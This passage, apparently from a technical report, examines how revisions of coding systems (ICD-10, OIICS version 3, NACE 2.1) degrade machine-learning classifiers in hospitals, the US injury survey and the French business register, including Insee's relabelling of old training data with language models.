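One possible reason is that the published list of codes contains only ICD-10 codes for five of the nine illnesses, including diabetes and heart failure. If the list is complete, the inputs for these illnesses were zero for every patient in the training data and became one for some patients after the switch. The neural network also divided each input by a measure of how much it had varied in training, and dividing by a number close to zero can turn a one into a very large number. The logistic regression did not rescale its inputs, and training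 would have left its weights for the always-zero inputs near their small starting values. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both results. If it is right, much of the fall came from how the team built this model, and listing the codes from both ICD versions might have prevented it.

The models without ICD codes also declined, mostly in 2017–2019. By then the hospital was taking far fewer samples to look for infections. Screening tests for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86% between the first period and the last. This affected the labels, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered both antibiotics and a microbiology sample. A later sample could therefore make the same illness appear to start later. The average onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after the start of intensive care. Clinicians told the team that the hospital's recent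 acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its patients and practices.

The study did not account for retraining, which a hospital might have done during the decade. Its figures also do not describe the real Epic and Dascena products.

### Predicting codes from doctors' notes

Grundmann and colleagues disputed the finding that the switch did so much damage. They tested language models that use the notes available when a patient arrives to predict the diagnoses and procedures that coders will record at discharge. The models never receive the codes as inputs.

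The team trained the models on ICD-9 codes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the database that ends in 2012. For the later patients in MIMIC-IV, they used the official tables to translate ICD-10 codes back into ICD-9. They chose this direction because it usually maps a detailed code to a more general one, which leaves fewer possible translations. They also kept only the first three digits of each code.

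Prediction of diagnoses was almost as good for patients whose codes had been translated as for those originally coded in ICD-9. One model, CORe, had an AUC of 79.7% on the translated codes and 79.4% on the original ones. Another, ProtoPatient, had 77.0% and 77.1%. For procedures, ProtoPatient's AUC was lower on the translated codes (85.9% against 89.6%), while CORe's was higher. (The article dates the switch to 2012, but this comparison uses the version of the codes, so the mistake does not affect it.)

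These results are compatible with those of the sepsis study. Doctors wrote their notes in the same language after October 2015, so the models' inputs stayed similar, and translating the new codes back to ICD-9 restored the old targets. The test was easier than real use because the team removed every admission that had a code without an automatic translation. One common example is the ICD-10 code for a single, unspecified episode of major depression, which could become either of two ICD-9 codes in different three-digit groups. Five such codes accounted for 62% of the remaining problem cases, so the test left out some common diagnoses.

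AUC also does not show one of the main effects of a revision, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. If a new coding rule doubles the number of patients with the diagnosis, the model may rank patients as well as before even though its predicted total is only half the new count.

### General methods for robustness

Some training methods are meant to keep a model accurate when its data change, whatever the reason. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds on MIMIC-IV. The first looks for patterns that hold in every period of the training data, in the hope that they will also hold later. The second also uses up to 1,500 unlabelled records from the later period and trains the model to form similar internal representations of earlier and later patients.

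The models predicted sepsis, death, a long stay and the need for a ventilator. Neither kind of method meaningfully improved on ordinary training on the same patients from 2008–2016, with some models slightly better and others slightly worse. Adding data from 2011–2016 to ordinary training on 2008–2010 helped more, raising the AUC for 2017–2019 by up to 0.049.

Guo and colleagues expressed the sepsis results per 100 patients. In 2017–2019, about 11 of every 100 would develop sepsis. The model trained on 2008–2010 data would miss five of them and raise 32 false alarms. A model trained in the ordinary way on 2008–2016 data would miss three and raise 29 false alarms. One of the special methods would also miss three, with 28 false alarms.

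The study did not investigate what caused the decline, so it does not directly test how these methods cope with new codes. There is still reason to expect little from them, because if a disease has one code until 2015 and another afterwards, neither code has a stable relation to the outcome across all the years. The translation tables show that the two codes mean the same thing, but a method that looks for stable patterns does not have this information and may learn to ignore both.

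### Separating the codes from everything else

A comparison of 2008 with 2019 includes every change in the hospital's treatments, software and patients. Removing the codes and retraining, as in the sepsis study, is a better test because both versions of the model are then tested on the same patients, under the same changes in care. It still cannot show what would have happened if the hospital had kept ICD-9. Researchers would need the same admissions coded in both systems to show that. An easier improvement would be to compare ICD-9 and ICD-10 admissions from within the 2014–2016 range, which would leave less time for anything else to change.

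Zhou and colleagues found that MIMIC-IV models for predicting death in intensive care were fairly stable over time. They warn that the dataset's three-year date ranges may have smoothed out real changes. They also studied five-year survival in US cancer registries, where the year of diagnosis is known. For lung cancer, the AUC of newly trained models jumped in 1983 and again in 1988, when the registries introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread.

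The codes introduced in 1988 ended in 2003, and many models that had learned to rely on them suddenly became less accurate. Models trained only on the previous four years were the most vulnerable. Those with training data from before 1988 had also learned to predict survival without the codes, and they avoided the drop even when both kinds of model had the same amount of training data. The coding changes are a likely cause because the timing matches several known dates. However, these changes added and removed whole inputs, which is more drastic than replacing one diagnosis code with another.

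### Translating records into a shared vocabulary

Developers can avoid unfamiliar codes by translating all records into one vocabulary before training. *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of six models trained on health records, does this for patients at Columbia University's medical centre, converting ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 with the official tables. If an old code has several successors, the paper uses the most frequent one, or a more general code if that successor is not in the hospital's data. It drops old codes that are missing from the tables.

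The inputs then use the same codes before and after the switch, but the frequencies of those codes may still differ. When an old code has several successors, every old record with that code gets the same one, so the rarer successors appear too rarely in the older data. This difference can affect a model in the same way as a change in patients' health.

Local codes often have no official translation. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) aligns data from several health systems to a single vocabulary, with ICD-10 for diagnoses. It matches the remaining codes by comparing their descriptions and accepts a match only if the descriptions are similar enough.

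*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer test of models that used a shared vocabulary, on Stanford records from 2009 to 2021. The team first trained a model to predict each patient's codes for the next day, then used what it had learned to predict outcomes such as death and readmission. The model also received the broader categories above each code, so a specific kind of earwax blockage also counted as a disorder of the external ear. On tasks where performance declined, its AUC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for a simpler model based on which codes a patient had. Both models used the shared vocabulary, so the difference between them doesn't show whether the vocabulary helped.

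The broader categories can help with rare or new codes. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) found that building the ICD hierarchy into a model improved its predictions. Models that represented the hierarchy as a graph transferred better to other datasets than models that added the broader categories to the patient's sequence of codes. But a revision can also change the hierarchy, as ICD-11 did for stroke.

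### Replacing codes with their descriptions

Most health-record models learn a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each code, so a new code has none. A newer approach calculates the vector from the code's description. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that can already process medical terms and keeps it unchanged throughout. This model turns the description of each diagnosis, test or drug into a vector, and a second model learns from the order of these vectors in a patient's history. Numerical results, such as a blood sugar level, go through a separate part of the model. A new code with a readable description gets a meaningful vector immediately.

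Guo and colleagues tested PORTER at a children's hospital in Toronto by changing the names of everything in the records while keeping the patients and outcomes the same, which removes the changes in care that complicate the MIMIC-IV studies. PORTER had learned from the names in a standard research vocabulary, and the test used the hospital's own names, only two of which were identical to names in that vocabulary.

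Across 74 prediction tasks, the average AUC was 0.884 with the original names and 0.848 with the new ones. A conventional model trained from scratch on the new names reached 0.873. Replacing the descriptions with random vectors lowered the average AUC with the new names to 0.780. The descriptions closed about three quarters of the gap between random vectors and full retraining.

The team reports that PORTER recovered 97.1% of the retrained model's AUC. This figure overstates the recovery because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Counting only the part above 0.5, PORTER recovered about 93%. The result also relied on a new final layer for each task, which the team fitted using patients with known outcomes. A hospital would not have such data for the new codes on the first day after a revision.

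PORTER's advantage was smaller when the team moved it to MIMIC-IV. Its average AUC was 0.823, compared with 0.810 for a conventional model from Toronto, even though the conventional model had to discard 69% of the events as unrecognised. A conventional model trained on MIMIC-IV itself scored 0.848.

Descriptions can also help when the model has to predict the codes. In *Bridging the Version Gap*, Liu and Nguyen (2026) trained a model that compares a clinical note with the description of each code and estimates whether the code applies. The same model can therefore learn from both ICD-9 and ICD-10 records, even though most codes have no exact match in the other version. Adding ICD-9 records to the training data raised its F1 score on rare ICD-10 codes from 8.4 to 10.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of predicted codes that are right with the share of correct codes the model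 finds. For frequent codes, the overall F1 score rose only from 57.5 to 58.0.

The gain on rare codes is useful because about 18,000 of the 26,000 ICD-10 codes in the data appear fewer than ten times. A score of 10.7 is still far too low for automatic coding. Because the training data included ICD-10 records, the experiment shows that old records remain useful after a revision, but it does not show that a model can be trained without new ones.

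Both PORTER and the coding model depend on descriptions that reflect what the codes mean in practice. They can recognise a renamed disease, but they cannot detect a change in a code's rules if its description stays the same. For example, the old and new codes for "other specified bacterial diseases" would get the same vector although they cover different diseases.

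## The US injury coder whose categories were replaced in 2023

Each year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 short descriptions of workers' injuries and illnesses from a sample of employers, through its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. A machine-learning model assigns codes to most of them. In 2023 the Bureau replaced the system behind five of the six codes that the model assigns. The revision affected the codes this model is trained to predict, whereas in the hospital models that predicted death or sepsis, revised codes were inputs.

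### Six codes for each case

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Alexander Measure, 2017) gives a typical case. A registered nurse was helping a patient into a wheelchair when the patient slipped, and the nurse suffered a lower-back strain trying to catch her. The case gets one occupation code from the Standard Occupational Classification and five codes from the Bureau's Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS). The OIICS codes record the nature of the injury (a strain), the part of the body (lower back), the event (overexertion in catching), the source (the patient) and any secondary source (none here).

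Staff used to assign all the codes by hand, often inconsistently. When regional experts coded the same 1,000 cases, pairs of them agreed only about 70% of the time on average. The job title "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two occupation codes equally well.

The Bureau began automating occupation codes with the 2014 survey, using logistic regression. In symbols,

p = softmax(Wx + b),

where x records which words and other features appear in a case, W and b are weights learned from cases that people had already coded, and p gives a probability for every possible code. If the highest probability is above a threshold t, the Bureau accepts that code. Otherwise, a person codes the case. The share coded automatically is therefore the share of cases for which

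max p > t.

To choose the threshold t, the Bureau needed cases with reliable answers. It sent each of 1,000 cases from 2011 to three of its experts in different regions, and the national office settled any disagreements. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure describes trying every threshold between 0 and 100%, using the model's code when its probability was above the threshold and the human code when it was below, to find the one that gave the best combined result. This works because the model's probabilities are close to its actual chances of being right. Measure also recommends holding back a sample of cases to keep checking the model.

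On the same 1,000 cases, Measure compared the usual manual process, including its reviews, with logistic regression and a newer neural network, with each method coding every case:

| Share of codes correct | Manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Body part | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
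| Secondary source | 79.4% | no model | 85.0% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |

The neural network builds up each word from its letters, which helps with misspellings such as "lansaper" for "landscaper". It also takes account of word order, which helps distinguish a man falling on a car from a car falling on a man (both examples are from Oh 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). A single network assigns all six codes, so what it learns for one task can help with the others.

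The Bureau later switched to a transformer, a type of neural network. The model had already been trained on a large body of general text and needed only further training on the survey's cases. Oh dates this change to 2021, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a 2025 statement to the White House budget office, dates it to survey year 2020. By 2022 the model was assigning about 92% of all codes.

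### What the new version changed

Version 3 of OIICS replaced a version that had been in use since 2011. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*, the revision was comprehensive and caused a series break from reference year 2023. The Bureau gave the new series new identifiers in its public databases, so a program that downloads an old series gets data that end in 2022 instead of data with a false jump.

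Measure's and Oh's slides both use the example of a sanitation worker who slips on a wet gym floor and fractures an arm, but three of the codes differ. The code for the nature of the injury changes from 111 to 124, the event code from 422 to 4312, and the source code from 6620 to 6624. The codes for the arm and the occupation stay the same.

The draft that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2020 with its *Request for Comment* keeps the number 111 but uses it for intracranial injuries. If a frozen model labels a fracture 111, software that only checks whether the number is valid will accept it as an injury inside the skull. The draft also requires any case with nature code 111 to have the brain as its body part, so a check based on that rule would flag the sanitation worker's fractured arm.

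Other changes affected the categories themselves:

- The old version had separate nature codes for the same medical condition depending on whether it came from repeated use or a single injury. The new version merges them and records the difference only under event.
- Some cases fit several codes, and an order of precedence decides which one wins. This rule used to apply only to events, but now it also applies to the nature of the injury.
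- Injuries by animals moved. CDC's *About OIICS* lists them with violence in the old version, while the National Safety Council's *Top Work-related Injury Causes* lists contact with animals under the new heading "contact incidents".
- New codes cover technologies such as drones and self-driving vehicles.

The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, warns readers to be careful when comparing the new figures with earlier ones. Its pages are inconsistent about which version of the categories applies. *Contact Incidents* describes the 2023–2024 figures for nonfatal injuries as using the old categories, but the Bureau coded them under the new ones.

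### Five codes revised and one left alone

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the share coded automatically for each task. The last column here is the average of the six:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Source | Secondary source | Event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% | 85% |
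| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% | 81% |

The 2023 revision resembles a natural experiment because the Bureau revised the five injury codes and left the occupation codes alone. The average share for the injury codes fell 14.2 points, from 93.8% to 79.6%, while the share for occupation rose 6 points. A difference-in-differences calculation, like the one for the pregnancy checkbox, would give an effect of −14.2 − 6, or about −20 points.

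That figure is probably too large. It is right only if the injury codes would also have gained 6 points without the revision, which would have taken them to almost 100%. The two groups had also changed by different amounts before, with the injury codes gaining 27 points between 2020 and 2021 and occupation gaining 16. Occupation is more useful for ruling out explanations that would have affected all six codes, such as a general problem with the software or shorter descriptions from employers.

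The fall in 2020 shows that the share can drop sharply without a revision. The pandemic may have contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2.5 million workplace injuries and illnesses in private industry in 2024* (2026) reports 10,800 respiratory illnesses in 2019 and 428,700 in 2020, and training data from earlier years would have contained few similar cases. But occupation fell the most, by 25 points, and a new virus should not make job titles much harder to classify. The Bureau may also have set stricter thresholds while it introduced a new model. Whatever the cause, the 2020 fall affected all six codes, whereas in 2023 only the revised ones fell.

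A revision doesn't always lower the share of codes assigned automatically. When the Bureau adopted new occupation codes in 2019, the share for occupation rose from 86% to 90%, though the changes to the codes were not extensive.

### Testing other explanations for 2023

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' table gives no reason for the 2023 fall, but its 2024 *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, submitted to the budget office, attributed it to "added noise from reduced training data" during the move to version 3. The Bureau said it had expected the decline and described it as temporary.

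This fits the pattern in the table. Old cases still had valid occupation codes, so the model could keep learning from all of them, but many of their injury codes were no longer correct. If the Bureau trained on fewer cases, that would also explain why body part fell by 13 points even though some of its codes, like the one for the arm, kept their numbers. The model would have had fewer examples of those codes too.

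The mix of cases changed as well. Respiratory illnesses in private industry fell from 365,000 in 2022 to 100,200 in 2023. COVID-19 cases are probably easy to code, since many of their descriptions are much the same, so having fewer of them could lower the share even if the model was just as good on everything else.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that respiratory illnesses made up a share w of the cases in 2022 and that the model coded all of them automatically. Then, for nature of injury, the share coded automatically among the other cases was

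(0.95 − w) / (1 − w).

The survey collects details only for cases serious enough to cause days away from work, a job transfer or restricted duties. The National Safety Council's figures for 2023–2024 show about 735,000 cases a year with days away from just the three leading types of event. If 2022 was similar, respiratory illnesses were at most about a third of the total. With w at one third, the formula gives 92.5%, so even if every respiratory case had disappeared, the share would have fallen by only 2.5 points, not the 23 it actually fell. To explain the whole fall, respiratory illnesses would have had to make up 82% of the cases in 2022.

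The mix of cases could matter more for source, where the same calculation gives a fall of 4 points, compared with the actual fall of 8. The mix is therefore a poor explanation for the large falls but may have contributed to the smaller ones.

In 2023 the Bureau also began importing case details that employers had already sent to the federal workplace safety regulator. It imported 17,400 cases, less than 7% of the more than 250,000 it codes each year. Even if the model had coded none of them, the effect would have been too small to explain most of the declines, and the share for occupation should have fallen too.

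A change in the thresholds is harder to rule out. The Bureau could have raised them for the injury codes alone, as a precaution with an unfamiliar system. The revision would still have caused the fall, but partly through the Bureau's caution rather than the model's lower confidence. The Bureau's statements do not give the thresholds for either year.

### What the share says about accuracy

The share coded automatically measures how much work the Bureau gives to the model. The accuracy of the final data also depends on how often the model and the people are right:

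accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·h,

where s is the share coded automatically, a the model's accuracy on those cases and h the accuracy of the people who code the rest. In this invented example, s falls from 95% to 72%, as it did for nature of injury:

| Invented example | s | a | h | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 95% | 92% | 60% | 90.4% |
| After, with a cautious model | 72% | 95% | 75% | 89.4% |
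| After, with an overconfident model | 72% | 85% | 75% | 82.2% |

People do better after the revision in this example because they receive some easier cases that the model used to handle. The same fall in s can occur with almost no loss of accuracy or with a loss of 8 points. Finding out which happened requires a new set of expert-coded cases, because the 1,000 cases from 2011 were coded with the old codes. The Bureau's statements give no accuracy figures for version 3.

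The share would also have been a poor way to detect the revision if nobody had known about it. Given similar descriptions in 2023, a frozen model would have produced similar probabilities, so about as many cases would have passed the threshold as before, and fractures would still have been labelled 111 with high probability. The share fell because the Bureau had retrained the model on the new codes and the new model assigned lower probabilities to its answers, or because the Bureau had decided to trust it less.

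If a team retrains its model, the threshold keeps some bad codes out of the statistics by sending doubtful cases to people. This meant more work for the human coders, who had to assign 28% of nature codes, up from 5%, and 19% of all codes, up from 8%. They were also new to version 3. People and models make different mistakes, so changing who codes the cases can slightly shift the published counts, on top of the change in categories.

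### Retraining and a slow recovery

Measure anticipated this problem in 2017, warning in a paper that the Bureau might not have enough cases coded under the new systems to retrain its models and would have to return to manual coding until it did. Measure hoped that the neural network would need less new data than logistic regression, which links words directly to codes. The network had learned, for example, that "RN", "nurse" and "Nurses" mean nearly the same thing, which stays useful when the codes change.

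The Bureau returned only partly to manual coding, as the model still assigned 81% of codes in the first year of version 3. This is consistent with Measure's hope, but the transformer had replaced the 2017 network by then, and nobody ran logistic regression alongside it for comparison. The Bureau does not say in its statements where the first training data for version 3 came from. It may have translated old codes where the translation was clear, or had people relabel old cases, as the French statistics office did for its industry classifier.

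A shortage of examples probably reduces accuracy most for rare codes. Even with 1.3 million cases available under the old version, the 2017 network's average F1 score across the nature codes was 54.0 out of 100, although it coded 91.1% of cases correctly. The average gives a code with a handful of cases as much weight as one with thousands. A code new in version 3 starts with no examples unless someone relabels old cases.

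The Bureau of Labor Statistics added the 2023 survey cases to the training data before coding those from 2024. Partway through the 2024 coding, the model had assigned 84% of codes, up one point from 83% at the equivalent stage a year earlier. In its 2025 statement, the Bureau called the 84% an improvement, but it was comparing it with the figure for the whole of 2023, which had dropped to 81% by the end. These figures are averages that include occupation codes, so they do not show how far the injury codes have recovered. The Bureau expects the model to return to its earlier level "over the coming years" as it collects more cases under version 3.

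## How the French statistics office moved its industry classifier to new codes

Insee, the French statistics office, gives every business in France a code for its main activity. The founder describes the activity in a few words on a registration form, and a machine-learning classifier suggests a code. Insee trained the current classifier on 2.7 million of these descriptions, labelled under version 2.0 of NACE, the European industry codes. The EU has since revised NACE to version 2.1. As in the US injury survey, this changed the codes that the model predicts, so the old descriptions were still useful, but many needed new labels.

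Errors in single records matter because the code has many uses outside statistics. Masson (2026), in *De nouvelles nomenclatures d’activités*, mentions tax collection and business licences among them. In a circular, the Ministère de l'Économie (2026) warned officials that many regulations and private contracts refer to the codes, and that 17 million businesses, establishments and other organisations would get new ones. Statistics Sweden, which is recoding its own register, requires both the totals and the codes of individual units to be right in *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025).

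### Fifteen more codes, 181 ambiguous ones

France divides some of the European classes further, and its most detailed categories are known as sub-classes. Their number rises from 732 to 747, by Masson's count. (The project's 2026 slides give the change as 746 to 732, which is the wrong way round. Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025) has 732 before and 746 after.)

The small net change hides larger ones that cancel out. The number of European classes rose by 36, from Insee's earlier count of 615 to 651, while the extra categories created by French subdivisions fell from 117 to 96. For relabelling, what counts is how many successors each old code has:

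| Possible new codes | Number of old codes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 551 |
| 2 | 109 |
| 3 to 5 | 60 |
| 6 to 9 | 7 |
| 21 to 38 | 5 |

The five codes in the last row are probably from retail. Masson explains that the old version separated sales in shops, at markets and online, whereas the new one classifies retailers mainly by what they sell. An old code for online sales could therefore map to a new code for almost any product.

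Of the 732 old codes in the crosswalk, 181 (25%) are one-to-many, but these codes cover 1.4 million of the 2.7 million training records (52%). They average about 7,900 training records each, three times as many as one-to-one codes. This is unsurprising, since statisticians have more reason to split a category that has grown large, and the revision paid special attention to growing activities such as online retail and platforms that connect buyers with sellers. An estimate based on the crosswalk alone would have predicted about half as many difficult records.

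A table cannot relabel those 1.4 million records, because the new code depends on facts about the business that the old code does not contain. In one of Insee's examples, the new code could be physiotherapy, traditional and alternative medicine, or other health activities. The description on the registration form will often show which one is right, so the new label depends on the input even when the old label is known.

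### Two codes for each new business

European statisticians adopted the detailed structure of NACE 2.1 in May 2022, and Insee adopted the French sub-classes in December 2023. The new codes take effect in France on 1 January 2027. Insee had several years' notice, but no descriptions labelled with the new codes existed until experts started producing them in mid-2024.

In the meantime, Insee planned to give each newly registered business both an old and a new code. Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2024) sets out who would check which:

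- In 2025, the old code would remain the main one, and people would review difficult cases. The classifier would assign the new code without human review.
- In 2026, the two would swap places, with people reviewing the new codes and the classifier assigning the old ones alone.

The 2024 plan assumed that the business register would officially adopt the new codes in 2026. According to a ministerial answer published by the French National Assembly, the official switch will take place at the start of 2027, but the register will already show the new codes in 2026. Insee will keep the old codes for some purposes after the official switch.

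The 2025 registrations were dual coded, but with more care taken over one code than the other. A comparability ratio calculated from them would combine the effect of the revision with the classifier's mistakes in the new codes. To separate the two, analysts would need a sample in which people had reviewed both codes.

Businesses already in the register are harder to recode. In 2024 Insee expected the crosswalk to determine the new code for a little over 40% of active units. Among units whose old code maps to several new ones, Insee still had a text description for only about 70%, because it deletes old descriptions for privacy reasons. For those without a description, it planned to use survey answers, data from partner organisations and, for some small businesses, the most common successor of the old code. Using the most common successor makes the rarer new categories too small, as with the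 translated hospital codes.

### Choosing from a short list

Insee needed far more labels than its experts could produce, so it used language models to relabel the old training data. The method follows the procedure that its experts used. For each record with a one-to-many code, the program goes through these steps:

1. It takes the description of the activity and any further details, such as a secondary activity or the legal form of the business.
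2. It looks up the old code in the crosswalk to get the list of possible new codes.
3. It puts the description, the old code and the official notes on each candidate into a prompt. The note on physiotherapy, for example, includes medical massage and excludes osteopaths and chiropractors.
4. A language model picks one candidate or answers that the description is too vague. It also states whether the old code fits the description, and how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 1.
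5. The program reads the answer, which has to be in a fixed format.
6. Three models do this separately, and the majority decides.

Insee calls the method rule-based augmented generation. The method limits which codes a language model can choose from, because models very often invented codes when they had more than 700 to choose from.

In the notation used earlier, the crosswalk sets P(new k | old j, x) to zero for every new code that is not a successor of j, and the language model uses the description, x, to choose among the successors. The US Census Bureau estimated the same factor with a logistic regression for each one-to-many code. Insee would have needed 181 of these regressions. It has only about 160 expert labels per one-to-many code, and some of these codes have more than 30 successors, so many of the regressions would have had very little training data. A language model can use the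 written notes instead.

The method needs a business's old code, so it cannot code new registrations. It would also be slow. When Insee rebuilt its production classifier, it aimed for an answer in less than 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor. Insee therefore uses the language models once to label the training data, then trains a much smaller model on those labels.

### Three votes from two models

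The voters were a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the same model in a "thinking" mode that reasons before it answers, and a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. SSPHub's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026), the project's web page, gives 235 billion for Qwen and 27 billion for Gemma. The slides' figures are almost certainly right, because one experiment is labelled "qwen3-6-35b-moe". The difference matters to another office planning the same job because a 235-billion-parameter model needs much more memory.

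About 25 experts labelled some 30,000 businesses directly in the new codes, nearly all with one-to-many old codes. Insee compared the models' answers with theirs:

| | Records per second | Correct, all cases | Correct, when the model found the description clear enough | Correct, when the true code was on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 13 | 75.2% | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, thinking | about 1 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 84.1% |
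| Gemma | 8 | 75.2% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Majority vote | | 78.3% | | 86.9% |

The vote is 2.6 points better than the best single model. That is a useful gain, given that two of the three votes come from the same model and probably share many mistakes. Replacing one of those two votes with one from a third, unrelated model might help more.

Most of the running time comes from the thinking mode. At these speeds, a million records would take about 21 hours with Qwen and 35 with Gemma, but nearly 12 days with Qwen in thinking mode. On its own, the thinking mode improved accuracy by only half a point. It may contribute more to the vote, but the table doesn't show results for a vote without it.

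### How often the experts agreed

The experts often disagreed with each other, so a score of 78.3% is not as low as it looks for labels that will train another model. When three experts labelled the same cases independently, all three chose the same code in 62% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%.

These two figures also show how often a pair of experts agrees. In the 62%, all three possible pairs agree. In the other 34% with a majority, one pair out of three does. The average is

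0.62 + 0.34 / 3 ≈ 0.73.

Two experts would therefore agree about 73% of the time, close to the 70% for pairs of coders in the US injury survey. The models' vote matched the expert label slightly more often than that. If Insee chose unusually difficult cases for the three-way test, this comparison makes the models look better than they are, but they don't seem to be much worse than a single expert.

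Disagreement among experts also limits the score that any method can reach. If the majority answer of three experts is always right, but the test uses the label of only one of them, that expert is in the minority in a third of the cases with a two-to-one split. A perfect coder would then score about 0.62 + 0.34 × 2/3, or 85%. Part of the gap between 78.3% and 100% is therefore noise in the expert labels. Insee likewise attributes a substantial share of the disagreements to ambiguous descriptions and mistakes in the old codes.

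Insee published the official French notes on the new codes in October 2025, after the experts had labelled most of the test cases. If they were working from drafts, this may explain some of their disagreements. The models' score would be easier to judge against a much simpler rule, such as always choosing the most common successor, which is right at least half the time for an old code with two successors.

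### Searching all the codes instead

An alternative method ignores the old code and uses a standard technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program compares the description with the official notes on all the new codes and passes the five closest matches to the language model, which chooses one. This method needs neither a crosswalk nor old labels, so it would also work for a brand-new classification.

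Insee ran both versions with the same Qwen model on 28,499 one-to-many cases, changing only the source of the candidates. In either version, the answer is right only if the true code is among the candidates and the model then picks it:

accuracy = P(true code among candidates) × P(model picks it, if it is there).

| | True code among candidates | Model picks it, if it is there | Overall accuracy |
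|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the crosswalk | 90.0% | 83.4% | 75.3% |
| Candidates from free retrieval | 83.5% | 78.1% | 65.3% |

(Multiplying the first two columns gives 75.1% and 65.2%, slightly different from the published totals.)

Insee concludes that the search is the bottleneck, because free retrieval trails the crosswalk by 6.5 points in finding the true code and, by Insee's account, by 3 points in choosing it from the candidates. But Insee's table shows a gap of 5.3 points in choosing. If free retrieval found the true code as often as the crosswalk does, its accuracy would rise to 0.900 × 0.781, or 70.3%. If instead the model chose as well from the retrieved candidates as from the crosswalk's, accuracy would rise to 0.835 × 0.834, or 69.6%. Each factor therefore accounts for about half of the ten-point difference in accuracy between the two methods.

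Choosing the right code is harder after a search than with the crosswalk, partly because the search looks for codes that resemble the description, so the wrong candidates are often plausible too. The search also always returns five candidates, whereas most one-to-many codes in the crosswalk have only two successors. Returning more candidates did not help, because the list included the true code more often but the model picked it less often. To catch up with the crosswalk, a search program would probably have to improve both how often the list includes the true code and how often the model picks it.

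### Mistakes inherited from the old codes

In 10% of cases, the true code was not on the crosswalk's list. Insee attributes these cases to wrong old codes. If a business had the wrong code under NACE 2.0, the crosswalk lists that code's successors, so the language model cannot choose correctly however clear the description is. It can only report that the old code does not fit or that none of the candidates does.

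The records with one-to-one codes have no such safeguard, because the table converts all 1.3 million of them without any model or person rereading the description. If their old codes were wrong as often as those in the test, about 130,000 wrong labels would enter the new training data. The real number could be higher or lower, since the experts concentrated on one-to-many codes. So even when the crosswalk is completely reliable for a code, many of the records with that code can be wrong.

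Filtering out bad labels by the models' own confidence worked less well than Insee had hoped. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had used a confidence threshold with a model that gave reliable probabilities, but Insee's three language models generated their confidence scores as part of their answers, and all three were overconfident. Scores for right and wrong answers overlapped, so raising the threshold discarded labels faster than it improved the accuracy of the rest. Disagreement between the models may be a better sign of a bad label, because it depends on their answers rather than their stated confidence.

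### The retrained classifier

The final training set has about 2.3 million records, 1.3 million relabelled from the table and 1.0 million by the language models. It lacks about 400,000 of the original one-to-many records, so such records make up about 43% of the new training data, down from 52% of the old. Insee reports that the distribution of the predicted codes is nonetheless very close to that of the expert labels.

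Insee's classifier for the new codes was right about 80% of the time on a representative test set, about as accurate as the old classifier was in the old codes. Insee trained the new classifier on an earlier version of the labels and considers the current ones better, so the next classifier may be more accurate.

The classifier scores higher than the 78.3% achieved by the models that produced many of its labels, but the two figures cover different cases. The 78.3% is for one-to-many codes only, while the representative test also includes businesses with one-to-one codes, which the revision did not make any harder. Training can also average out random mistakes, because a few wrong labels for bakeries have little effect among thousands of right ones. However, the classifier will learn systematic mistakes, such as when all three votes regularly confuse two neighbouring codes.

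Overall accuracy is a limited measure for a system that assigns legally relevant codes. The classifier could have improved on the unchanged codes and got worse on the split ones while the average stayed at 80%. Separate figures for the two groups would show whether the businesses affected by the revision are now coded less accurately than before. Insee recommends labels of this kind only early in a transition, until people have labelled enough new cases.

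### Spain asked businesses for their new codes

Statistics Spain dealt with the same European revision by collecting more new labels. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) describes CodIA, a tool that suggests a new activity code from a description. A user recoding an existing business can also enter its old code, but unlike Insee's relabelling method, CodIA works without one.

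To collect training data, the office added a question about the new code to two large business surveys. It also surveyed 110,000 units whose old codes had several successors. The surveys produced about 420,000 examples, and a model trained on them was right 63% of the time on a test set that experts had checked. The model did badly on rare categories and on terms that appear in the official notes but hardly ever in the survey answers.

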